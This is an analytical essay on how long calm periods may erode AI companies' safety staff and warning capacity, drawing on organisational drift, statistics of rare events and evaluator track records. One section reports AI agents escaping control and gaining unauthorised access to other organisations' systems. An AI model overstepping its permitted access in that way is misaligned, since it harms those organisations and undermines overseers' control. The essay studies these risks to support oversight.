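# How long calm periods drive out the safety staff who would catch rare AI failures

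## What the claim says and whether AI has had a calm period

Companies that build advanced AI models employ some people whose main job is to look for ways those models could do harm. A company decides how many of these people to keep, and how much say to give them, partly by how dangerous its managers believe the models are. One worry in AI safety is that a long calm period reduces both. A calm period, or lull, is a stretch of years without a failure serious enough to change budgets or rules, though smaller incidents may occur. During a lull, companies and funders may come to value cautious staff less, and so lose the people who would have noticed a rare failure, meaning a harmful event so infrequent that most employees never see one while they work there.

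The worry amounts to a chain of causes:

1. Years pass without a serious failure.
2. Managers and funders lower their estimate of the danger.
3. Cautious staff get less money, less status and less of management's attention.
4. Some of them leave, nobody replaces them, and those who stay get out of practice.
5. A rare failure begins, and nobody with the skill and authority to stop it is watching.

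Any of these links could fail. A company might think the danger is small and keep its safety staff anyway, because customers or regulators expect it to. Staff might leave for reasons unrelated to the calm period. The last link is the hardest to check, because it depends on whether the people who left would have caught the failure if they had stayed.

### The staff in question

Safety researchers study why models misbehave and how to prevent it. Much of their work is alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) or interpretability (working out what a model is computing from its internal activity). Evaluators, some inside the company and some at outside bodies, test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Red teams try to talk a model out of its rules or get past the safeguards around it,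 then report what worked. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes red teaming as a way to probe for known failure modes. That limits its use for finding failures that nobody has met before.

An organisation's warning capacity is its ability to notice a rare failure in time and act on it. This depends on skill, money and authority as well as the number of safety staff. A critic who lacks independence, access to information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may "provide the appearance of scrutiny", as Kroll and colleagues put it, and change nothing. Warning capacity can therefore fall at a company whose safety headcount is steady or even growing.

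### Drift, forgetting and selection

A calm period could weaken an organisation by changing its practices, its memory or its membership, and these are easy to confuse. In organisational drift, people move towards less safe ways of working through small steps that each seem reasonable. Forgetting is the loss of lessons, as when a rule remains in place after everyone has forgotten the accident that prompted it. Selection is a change in who works there. If worried staff leave and unworried staff stay, the average opinion shifts even though nobody has changed their mind.

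An example of drift is a team shortening a six-week evaluation to four weeks and then to two because earlier models showed no problems. If the team drops a test because nobody remembers what it was for, that is forgetting. Selection has occurred if the one person who would have objected to either change has left for another job. These problems need different remedies. Good records help against forgetting, but they don't keep a worried employee from resigning.

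Most of the theory concerns drift. Its best-known version comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a departure from safety norms comes to count as normal because nothing has gone wrong. Shuttles had kept returning safely with damaged seals, and each return made the damage look more like what she called "an acceptable risk". Vaughan concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct", whereas the official inquiry had left the impression that managers knowingly broke rules to launch on time. If she is right, looking for reckless managers is of limited use, because competent people who follow procedure can take the same risks while sincerely believing they are safe.

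Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades on industrial risk, gave a more general account in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges. The company goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work stops being safe beyond the third. Managers press for efficiency and workers look for the least effort, and both pressures push work towards the edge of safety. People also constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion, the random jitter of particles in a fluid. Steady pressure makes these variations drift towards that edge. In his diagram, only campaigns for "safety culture" push against this drift.

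Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to cut costs in their own area. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks, surplus passengers and hurried docking together made the ship unstable, and no one was in a position to see their combined effect. He found the same "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" in court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

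In this account, pressure to reduce cost and effort causes drift, so drift can begin without a calm period. Quiet years matter because they give no information about where the limit of safe operation lies. They may also weaken the people who resist drift, who at an AI company would be largely the safety staff. The drift literature has much less on forgetting. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an explainer on the theory, notes that major accidents tend to widen safety margins only temporarily, but does not say how long the effect lasts.

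Drift is also suspiciously easy to find after an accident. The same explainer quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argued that departures from procedure may be just as common before good outcomes as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thought drift was usually "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle situations the procedures do not cover. Evidence that an AI company has changed its safety practices is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it has become less safe.

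### The argument from three disasters

In September 2026, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues applied this literature to the leading AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, to their knowledge the first sustained attempt to do so. They describe four mechanisms. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the burden of proof falls on those who urge caution rather than those who want to ship. The second is false assurance from prior success, in which companies treat a clean record as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and is released without incident, the company concludes that both the model and the tests were sound. The third is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from those who decide. A red team may document a serious finding but have no power to alter the release.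 The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight as regulators and companies grow comfortable with each other. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally supervised. Similarly, AI companies now largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

Of these mechanisms, only false assurance depends directly on a clean record. The erosion of oversight depends partly on one, because decades of mostly successful collaboration had built up the regulator's trust in Boeing. Production pressure and structural secrecy would operate just as well in a year full of accidents. So even if Barkett and colleagues are right about AI companies, much of what they describe is not an effect of calm.

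The authors argue by analogy, comparing AI companies with the organisations behind Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the 737 MAX. They chose these cases because they were thoroughly investigated, and investigations that thorough follow disasters. The choice leaves out every organisation that worked under the same pressures for decades without a catastrophe, so it cannot show how much those pressures raise the odds of one. The authors acknowledge that the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also concede that AI companies know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough while the organisational structure stays the same.

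The paper has little on selection. It cites the public departures of safety researchers between 2024 and 2026 as a sign that warnings were not reaching decision-makers, and it proposes a systematic study of their testimony. It does not examine whether those who left were more worried than those who stayed, or whether anyone took over their work.

### Has AI been calm?

By a simple count of incidents, AI has been getting less calm for years. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024; the yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically scans news in many languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident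 Roundup*, listed 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for the three months to January.

These figures are poor measures of danger. Atherton warns that entries can lag well behind events and that clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research. The 2026 batch contains a large group from Kosovo because he went back through local coverage that the international press had ignored. The database also leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. More use of AI will produce more incidents even if each use becomes safer, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Only 11 of the 148 entries concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), cybersecurity and related misuse, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation and 25 for political influence operations. Someone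 could read about deepfake scams every day without ever coming across the kind of failure that evaluators are there to catch.

Counts specifically of AI systems escaping their users' control are much higher. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with money from the UK's AI Security Institute, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The observatory can count only cases that users notice, recognise as important and post about publicly on X, so it believes that its total for 2026, which Eastern Eye (2026) put at more than 1,600, is too low. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least that many agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have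 caused harm in the outside world. The year's tally of agents misbehaving therefore ranges from dozens to tens of thousands, depending on who counts and what they count.

How calm a period seems also depends partly on the organisation. In a business survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. The other 92% either had no incidents or didn't notice them. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, but the same probably applies to AI developers, because managers set budgets largely by what has happened to their own organisation and may give little weight to the worldwide number of incidents.

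"No incidents" and "no catastrophe" are therefore different kinds of calm. AI has not yet had a catastrophe, meaning a model's own failure that indisputably killed large numbers of people. The most difficult case is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, which reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system, though how far the software was to blame remains contested. AI has never had a year without incidents, and July 2026 ended whatever calm was left. That month OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, noted in its review of the month that Anthropic had reported three cases of its Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies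 moved fast to lock their agents down, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do.

If AI has had a calm period, it is most likely the stretch from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to July 2026, which is less than four years and full of minor trouble. Normalization of deviance can happen even when there is minor trouble. There were many warnings about the space shuttle's seals, and people were reassured because each one ended harmlessly. The steady supply of misbehaving AI models with few known consequences arguably fits that pattern. Forgetting is a less plausible problem, because staff who watch models misbehave every week are unlikely to forget that models can do so.

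### Other reasons why safety teams shrink

Commercial competition is the most obvious alternative to the lull as an explanation for cuts to safety work. Kroll and colleagues describe a "permanent rush" in which organisations that fall behind schedule make up time by cutting into their safety margins. If competition of this kind were the cause, safety work would shrink in both calm and eventful years, and the cuts should cluster around rivals' product launches.

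Some departures are ordinary turnover. AI researchers change employers often, and if safety staff leave no faster than other engineers and the company fills their posts, it is not selectively losing safety staff. Reorganisation is harder to interpret. When a company dissolves a safety team and spreads its members across product groups, they may carry on much as before, or they may now answer to the managers whose releases they used to hold up. Outsiders can't tell which has happened from the disappearance of the team's name alone.

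The estimated risk may also have fallen for good reason. Safeguards may have improved, or careful tests may have failed to find a danger that people once feared, and a company that moved staff elsewhere on those grounds would be acting sensibly. Barkett and colleagues grant that departures and rewritten safety policies are as consistent with learning as with normalization. To distinguish the two, they suggest comparing successive versions of each company's policies with outside events. Revisions that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves would suggest normalization. Testing the effect of calm periods would also require measuring the time since the last serious failure. Safety work would have to shrink as that time grew, even in months when no competitor had launched anything.

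## What years without a failure prove about the danger and about those who warn of it

Simple statistics can show managers how far to lower their estimate of the danger after several quiet years. Similarly, a surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a disaster can't conclude that the risk is zero, but the clean record is some evidence that it is low. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes what statisticians call the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The surgeon's limit is therefore about 3%, or one disaster in 33 operations.

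The rule comes from finding the highest risk at which a clean record is still plausible. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If the risk were any higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty.

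After n years without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on the hazard rate (the probability of a serious failure in a given year) is roughly 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this shortcut for n above 30. For ten calm years, the shortcut gives 30% and the full equation gives 26%, so ten years without a serious failure are still compatible with a hazard rate of about one in four. Bringing the limit below 1% would take about 300 calm years. AI's own calm period, if it had one, was shorter than four years, and even four calm years leave the limit at 53%.

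Counting conversations instead of years gives a smaller figure but leaves the limit on yearly risk unchanged. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a year for ten years without a catastrophe. That makes ten billion trials, and the limit is three catastrophes per ten billion conversations. At a billion conversations a year, that is 0.3 catastrophes a year, or a 26% chance of at least one, the same as when counting years. If people then use the chatbot twice as much, the yearly limit roughly doubles. The conversations also aren't independent trials, because they all run on the same model. A weakness that nobody has yet triggered stays untested however many ordinary conversations take place.

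### How far a calm decade should move an estimate

An upper limit is the highest risk still compatible with the record, usually well above the most likely risk, so it is a poor guide to what a manager should believe. Bayes' rule gives an estimate if people state what they believed beforehand. It makes each hypothesis more or less credible according to how probable the record would be if that hypothesis were true.

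A company might think its annual hazard rate is either 1% or 0.1% and consider the two equally likely. At 1%, the chance of ten calm years is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. At 0.1%, it is 0.999^10, or 99.0%. A calm decade therefore lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 90.4 / (90.4 + 99.0), or about 48%.

The decade changes so little because a calm decade was likely under both hypotheses. The company's average estimate of the hazard falls from 0.55% to 0.53% a year, so a safety budget set in proportion to the danger would shrink by about 4%. The probability of the higher rate would fall to 10% only after more than 240 calm years, but one failure in the eleventh year would raise it to 90%.

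All this assumes that the hazard rate stays the same, as it roughly might for a dam or an established operation. But AI companies keep replacing their models, and each new model may have a different rate. In the extreme case, each new generation is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.1% annual chance of failure, whatever its predecessors' rates were. If a company has had nine calm years with older models and one with the current model, only that last year is evidence about the current model, and it lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 49.8%.

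Successive generations of AI models share training methods, safeguards and staff, so an old model's record is some evidence about a new one. But newer models tend to be more capable, and people give them more to do, so a fault that was harmless in a chatbot may be serious in an agent with access to a company's servers. If the danger grows with capability, the calm years came from the models least able to cause a serious failure, so they are a poor guide to the risk from later models.

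### The record of a person who warns

Companies also judge the people who warn them by how earlier warnings turned out. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. In 1% of years, which I'll call dangerous, a serious failure will happen unless somebody catches it. Evaluator A sounds the alarm in 90% of dangerous years and 10% of safe ones. Evaluator B sounds it less often, in 20% of dangerous years and 1% of safe ones. Evaluator C can't detect danger and sounds it in 10% of dangerous years and 10% of safe ones.

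| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm in ten years | 65% | about 10% | 65% |
| At least one correct warning in ten years | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that a given warning is correct | 8% | 17% | 1% |
| Chance that the year is dangerous although the evaluator is silent | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% |

A's figures come from multiplying the two rates. The chance of a false alarm (a warning followed by no failure) in any one year is 99% × 10%, or 9.9%, so A has only a 35% chance of going ten years without one. The chance of a correct warning is 1% × 90%, or 0.9% a year, and about 9% over the decade.

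A's most likely record over a decade is therefore at least one false alarm and no successes, while B's is no warnings. If none of the ten years is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that A raises more false alarms than B and a less than 4% chance that it raises fewer. A manager who compares the two records will usually prefer B.

Whether that preference is a mistake depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. In a thousand years, A would miss one failure and raise 99 false alarms, while B would miss eight failures and raise about ten false alarms. Hiring A therefore means seven fewer missed failures and 89 more false alarms. If the company acts on every warning and pays A and B the same, A is the better hire when a missed failure does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. For example, if a false alarm delays a release by two weeks, A is the better hire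 when a missed failure is worse than a six-month delay.

When A raises no alarm, the probability that the year is dangerous drops from 1% to 0.1%. When B raises none, it drops only to 0.8%, so a company that relies on B knows little more than it would with nobody in the job. Yet scoring evaluators by how often they are right would rank B above A, because A is wrong in 10% of years and B in just under 2%. It would rank an evaluator who never warned of anything above both, because that person would be wrong in only 1% of years.

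C makes A hard to defend, because C is useless but has the same record as A in a calm decade. Only a real danger can distinguish them, so some organisations plant faults for their evaluators to find. A's record can also suffer when the company heeds every warning and averts every failure, because A's correct warnings then look like false alarms unless someone investigates and finds the fault. In that case, the chance that A has at least one apparent false alarm in ten years rises to 68%.

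### How people read such records in practice

Managers make fairly predictable errors with records like these, and psychologists have reproduced some of them in experiments with small sums of money. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The others could press each of two buttons as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted.

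One of the six problems resembles a safety budget. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds, but only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction you would expect if the button-pressers gave rare events too little weight.

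Much of the reason is that the students had seen too few draws. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its probability implied chose to risk it, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

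Psychologists disagree about how much of this is a flaw in reasoning. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss Fox and Hadar's 2006 objection that sampling error alone could explain the gap, because people with small samples usually meet a rare event less often than its probability implies. Barron and Ursino argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. A company in a lull has a small sample under either explanation, since it can't observe extra years on demand, but the explanation affects the remedy. If sampling error were the whole explanation, telling managers the true odds would solve the problem, but nobody knows the true odds of serious AI failures.

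The experiment differs from a boardroom decision in that its "rare" events had probabilities of up to 20%, the stakes were small sums of money, and the students had minutes of experience rather than years. Hertwig and colleagues compare the two groups to doctors and parents who disagree about a vaccine. The parents read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after it, whereas the doctors have also given it to many patients and hardly ever seen one. Managers who have lived through many uneventful releases may resemble the doctors, and safety researchers who spend their days on written scenarios of disaster may resemble the parents. If so, the researchers may also overestimate the danger, because people who learn about rare events from descriptions tend to give them too much weight.

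Near misses could make up for the shortage of failures. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. If a company knew that one such event in ten ends in a serious failure, three near misses in a decade would imply a hazard rate of about 3% a year.

People tend to judge a near miss much as they judge a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The near-miss manager was rated about as well as the successful one, and both were rated significantly higher than the manager who failed, though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. The supplementary material shows that everyone in a later experiment saw the same failure data, and that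 one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more readily.

The situation came to feel less dangerous to the participants, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. If managers react the same way, one who can quote the correct hazard rate may still take bigger risks after a run of lucky escapes, and better statistics may not help much.

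The effect seems to reach beyond the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck were more willing to let their insurance lapse. But near misses don't always reassure people. Dillon, writing on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, says that some leave people feeling vulnerable and others leave them feeling resilient, and stresses that the same event can support either reading. According to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, a piece for workplace safety professionals, most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens, and safety staff are nearly alone in seeing them as warnings. The same event during a lull could therefore make managers more confident and evaluators more worried.

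### Being right once, and being lucky for years

After a failure, companies look for whoever predicted it. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that this is often a bad way to find good judgment. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the available information seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to a single striking signal predict them often and are occasionally right. The people who have correctly predicted an extreme event therefore include a disproportionate number who overreact.

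Denrell and Fang showed this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and several years of expert interest-rate and inflation forecasts collected by the Wall Street Journal. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme events, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, as Denrell (2013) reported in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few who predicted a period of high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

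Fang warned in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that companies may end up promoting managers who made a series of extreme predictions on intuition and neglected the data. After a serious AI incident, a company might likewise put whoever had warned most loudly in charge of its evaluation team, even if that person had relied on intuition and neglected the data.

The finding applies less directly to evaluators than to economists. Denrell and Fang's forecasters lost points equally for forecasts that were too high and too low, but a missed catastrophe can do far more harm than a needless delay, so Evaluator A would score badly on their measure and still be the better hire. Forecasters also can't change next quarter's inflation by predicting it, whereas an evaluator's warning, if it works, prevents the event that would have proved it right.

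A long run of good results can make a risky bet look like skill. A fund manager with no skill could bet the whole fund each year on a 90% chance of gaining 11% and a 10% chance of losing everything. On average the bet gains nothing, but 59% of managers who did this would get through five years with returns that looked brilliant.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. Postponing bonuses doesn't solve the problem, and neither does clawing them back if losses appear later. They also showed that even outright penalties for poor performance leave unskilled managers with a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled ones. To tell the two apart, investors need to see the positions a manager holds.

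*Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* offers somewhat more hope. It models managers who take hidden risks of rare, large losses to look skilled, and proposes long-term contracts that deter them by changing when they are paid according to their cumulative performance. Such a contract might work for a fund whose hidden bets go wrong every few years, but if serious failures come once in a century, most managers will have retired before it has much effect.

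A manager who cuts safety work is in a similar situation to the unskilled fund manager, though he may be acting in good faith. The cuts save money every year and rarely lead to a loss. Over ten years, an executive who found a cheaper way of staying safe and one who stopped paying for protection may report identical results. To tell them apart, a board would have to look at what the company still tests and who can stop a release, much as an investor would look at the fund's positions.

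### When cutting after a long calm is good reasoning

Calm years are still evidence of safety, and how much they should count depends on what people feared beforehand. Suppose the company had thought that its hazard rate was either 20% or 1%, again with even odds. The chance of ten calm years is 11% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one. Ten calm years therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 11%, and the average hazard from 10.5% to 3%. Even four calm years reduce the probability of the higher rate to 30%. If the company had sized its safety team for the original estimate, it would be ignoring this evidence if it refused to reconsider the team's size. People who said at the outset that a disaster was probably only a few years away would have been wrong, and a manager could reasonably trust their next forecast less.

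Using upper limits to justify caution can also overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its overestimates compound when people combine several risks. Suppose an evaluator worries about ten kinds of failure and has seen none of them in 300 trials. The rule gives an upper limit of 1% for each kind, so the evaluator might add these up and report a total risk of 10%. But the 300 trials contained no failure of any kind, so applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives an upper limit of 1%.

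*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly against deliberate pessimism, saying it is "better to be candid than conservative". Using upper limits to be conservative may backfire once the numbers go into a decision. Being candid means using everything one knows and showing the full range of uncertainty. In an AI company, that knowledge would include test results, the quality of the safeguards and what happened at other companies. A manager with good evidence of this kind may reasonably believe that the danger is far lower than the quiet years alone could prove.

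False alarms also do harm, because they delay products that people may benefit from and use up attention that a better warning would need. This harm matters more as the danger falls. If the hazard rate in the example above is 0.1%, A is a better hire than B only if a missed failure does about 128 times as much harm as a false alarm, up from 13 times at the higher rate. A manager who puts the ratio at 50 should prefer A at the higher rate and B at the lower one. It can therefore be right to replace an evaluator who warns often with one who warns rarely, or to dismiss C, whose departure would not reduce the company's ability to detect failures.

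That defence holds only if the hazard has really fallen, which calm alone can rarely establish. The company that began with even odds between 1% and 0.1% needs a cost ratio of about 23 to prefer evaluator A before its calm decade and about 24 after it. Unless its actual ratio lies between those two figures, the decade gives it no reason to change evaluators.

One way to judge a cut in safety staff is to compare its size with the strength of the evidence for it. A company that wrote down its estimate of the danger in advance can check whether the quiet years justify a 4% cut or a 70% one. Without a written estimate, managers can claim afterwards that they had thought the danger was very high and that the quiet years changed their minds. A new estimate is more credible if it came before the budget round and applied to all decisions about risk than if it appeared when somebody needed the money.

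Test results can be much stronger evidence than calm years. Suppose a test catches 80% of models with the higher hazard rate and wrongly flags 5% of those with the lower one. If the current model passes, the probability that it has the higher rate falls from 50% to 17%, about the same drop as 170 calm years would produce. A manager can therefore make a good case for cutting safety staff from such tests, but only a weak one from the absence of disasters. However, the evaluators produce these results, and each new model needs its own. A company that closes the evaluation team after a pass will have only the absence of disasters as evidence when the next model arrives.

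Before dismissing an evaluator as a crank, a manager should be able to say what happened after each of the evaluator's past warnings: whether anyone looked for the fault, whether they found one, and whether the company changed something that could have prevented the failure. If nobody investigated, the absence of a disaster afterwards is very weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Evaluators also have a responsibility to be specific, because no number of calm years can disprove a warning that "something will go wrong eventually". If they name the model, the kind of failure and the conditions under which it would occur, colleagues have a chance to show that the warning is mistaken.

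## How safety budgets shrink when nothing goes wrong

When a company moves people from prevention to output, its results usually improve at first. The harm comes later, and by then managers tend to blame something else. Repenning and Sterman called this the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), based on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors.

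In their model, output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on the company's capability, which is how much usable output it gets from each hour. Maintenance, training and tracing defects to their causes all add to capability, which wears away if people stop doing them. The trap works like this:

1. Output falls short of what managers want, so they press staff to produce more.
2. Staff give up breaks and work overtime. When they have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance and training.
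3. Output rises at once, because people spend more time producing and the machines haven't worn out yet.
4. Months or years later, the neglected machines break down more often and output falls.
5. Managers see a new shortfall and press harder, which leaves even less time for prevention.

Managers could escape at the fourth step by restoring maintenance, but by then they have usually learned the wrong lesson. Suppose a factory needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers under pressure gain two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. Managers see six extra hours but can't tell where they came from, so they conclude that the workers had been slacking and that pressure works. Only the two hours from breaks were extra work, so managers have overestimated the effect of pressure threefold. When machines start to fail months later, they blame the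 operators.

Promotions make this worse. Companies notice people who rescue failing projects but rarely notice those whose projects never got into trouble, so over time the rescuers fill the senior jobs and favour people like themselves.

In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, and that its plants were running 10–15% less. Repenning and Sterman describe how cost cuts can lead to this. Mechanics still have to fix whatever breaks, so the cuts reduce planned maintenance. More equipment then breaks, and repairs take up the time that was left for planned work.

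A team at Du Pont turned this account into a role-playing game for staff. At the plants that adopted its programme, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7%. Some of that difference may not be due to the programme, since better-run plants may have joined sooner. A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the game in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Its managers carried on because they had seen the same rise in the game, and the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

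The capability trap can occur without a calm period. Equipment broke down all the time at these plants, and frequent breakdowns can keep everyone too busy with repairs to work on prevention. But a member of Du Pont's team also predicted that once the problems became rare, the company would move people to other work and the problems would return. Du Pont did cut staff soon afterwards, which weakened the programme. The cuts were part of a general cost-saving drive, though, so they don't show that fewer breakdowns made managers complacent.

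An AI company could neglect its safety tests by moving the evaluators who write new ones over to help with a launch. The launch would happen sooner, and models would keep passing the old tests even after those tests had become inadequate for them. A factory discovers that it has neglected its pumps when they break, but if the failures that evaluators look for are rare, the company might not discover the problem with its tests for as long as the calm lasts.

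### Safety after a run of success

Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, used a computer simulation to study how safety habits decline. The simulated company has a backlog of tasks, and following the safety rules makes each task take longer. Staff follow the rules more closely when they feel in danger or when managers emphasise safety, and less closely when deadlines are tight. Managers emphasise safety only when there are more incidents than they consider acceptable. During a quiet spell, therefore, deadlines lead staff to skip safety work, and little counteracts that pressure.

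Staffing decisions make the decline hard to reverse. The company estimates how many people it needs from how long tasks currently take. If staff have been skipping safety checks, tasks take less time, so the company appears to need fewer people and reduces its staff over the following months. When managers later want the checks back, there aren't enough people to do them.

If an AI company cut its evaluation team to the size needed for two-week tests, it would have to hire and train people before a new manager could restore the old six-week tests. Until then, every full evaluation would delay a release.

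Lyneis and Madnick tried two kinds of extra pressure. In one run, the workload rose permanently by 5%. Incidents rose, managers reacted, the company hired more people, and the incident rate fell almost to its starting level. In another run, the workload went up and down at random, which did more damage even though the average stayed the same. From about the twentieth month, staff followed fewer rules and incidents rose. Managers' bursts of attention helped for a while but never fully reversed the damage, because no single busy spell was big enough to show that the company needed more people.

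The best remedy in the simulation was to hire as though staff would follow every rule. Incidents fell and stayed low, but each employee completed fewer tasks. Learning from past incidents helped much less on its own. A company that learned well but gave safety a low priority had lost many of its gains by the end of the third year, because better rules help little if nobody has time to follow them. Safe companies also have fewer incidents to learn from. Lyneis and Madnick thought NASA before the Challenger accident was in an especially bad position, with a weak safety culture and too few incidents to expose it.

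A simulation like this can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a decline, but not that real companies behave that way. The modellers assumed that managers relax when incidents are few. Their simulated company also had two to four incidents in a typical month, so incidents were not rare. The decline began with a fluctuating workload, and calm mattered because it removed managers' main reason to resist the decline.

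### Paying for disasters that don't happen

Funders have little to show for money spent on prevention. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost $10 billion, and a safety team costing $10 million a year halves that chance. On average, the team prevents $50 million of harm a year, five times what it costs. But the chance that it prevents a failure in any given decade is only about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the company spends $100 million over the decade on a team it would have been no worse off without. Even when the team does prevent a failure, the company may never find out.

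Politicians have a similar problem with natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When a county received more disaster relief, the president's party did better there. An estimated $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

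Preparedness appears to have been the better investment. Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth $49.4 million, or about $7.37 for each extra dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so the researchers also counted the benefits in later cycles, allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear each year, and estimated a total benefit of about $15 per dollar.

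Based on the study's standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the one-cycle figure is about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to carry out, and if those were the most urgent ones, additional spending would achieve less per dollar.

Disasters didn't correct the imbalance. Counties that suffered more damage got more relief but showed no measurable increase in preparedness. Interviews with officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, suggested one reason. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics attacked the government for failing to help victims, so it concentrated on helping them. An AI company criticised for its handling of an incident might likewise spend more on responding to incidents without spending more on looking for the next one.

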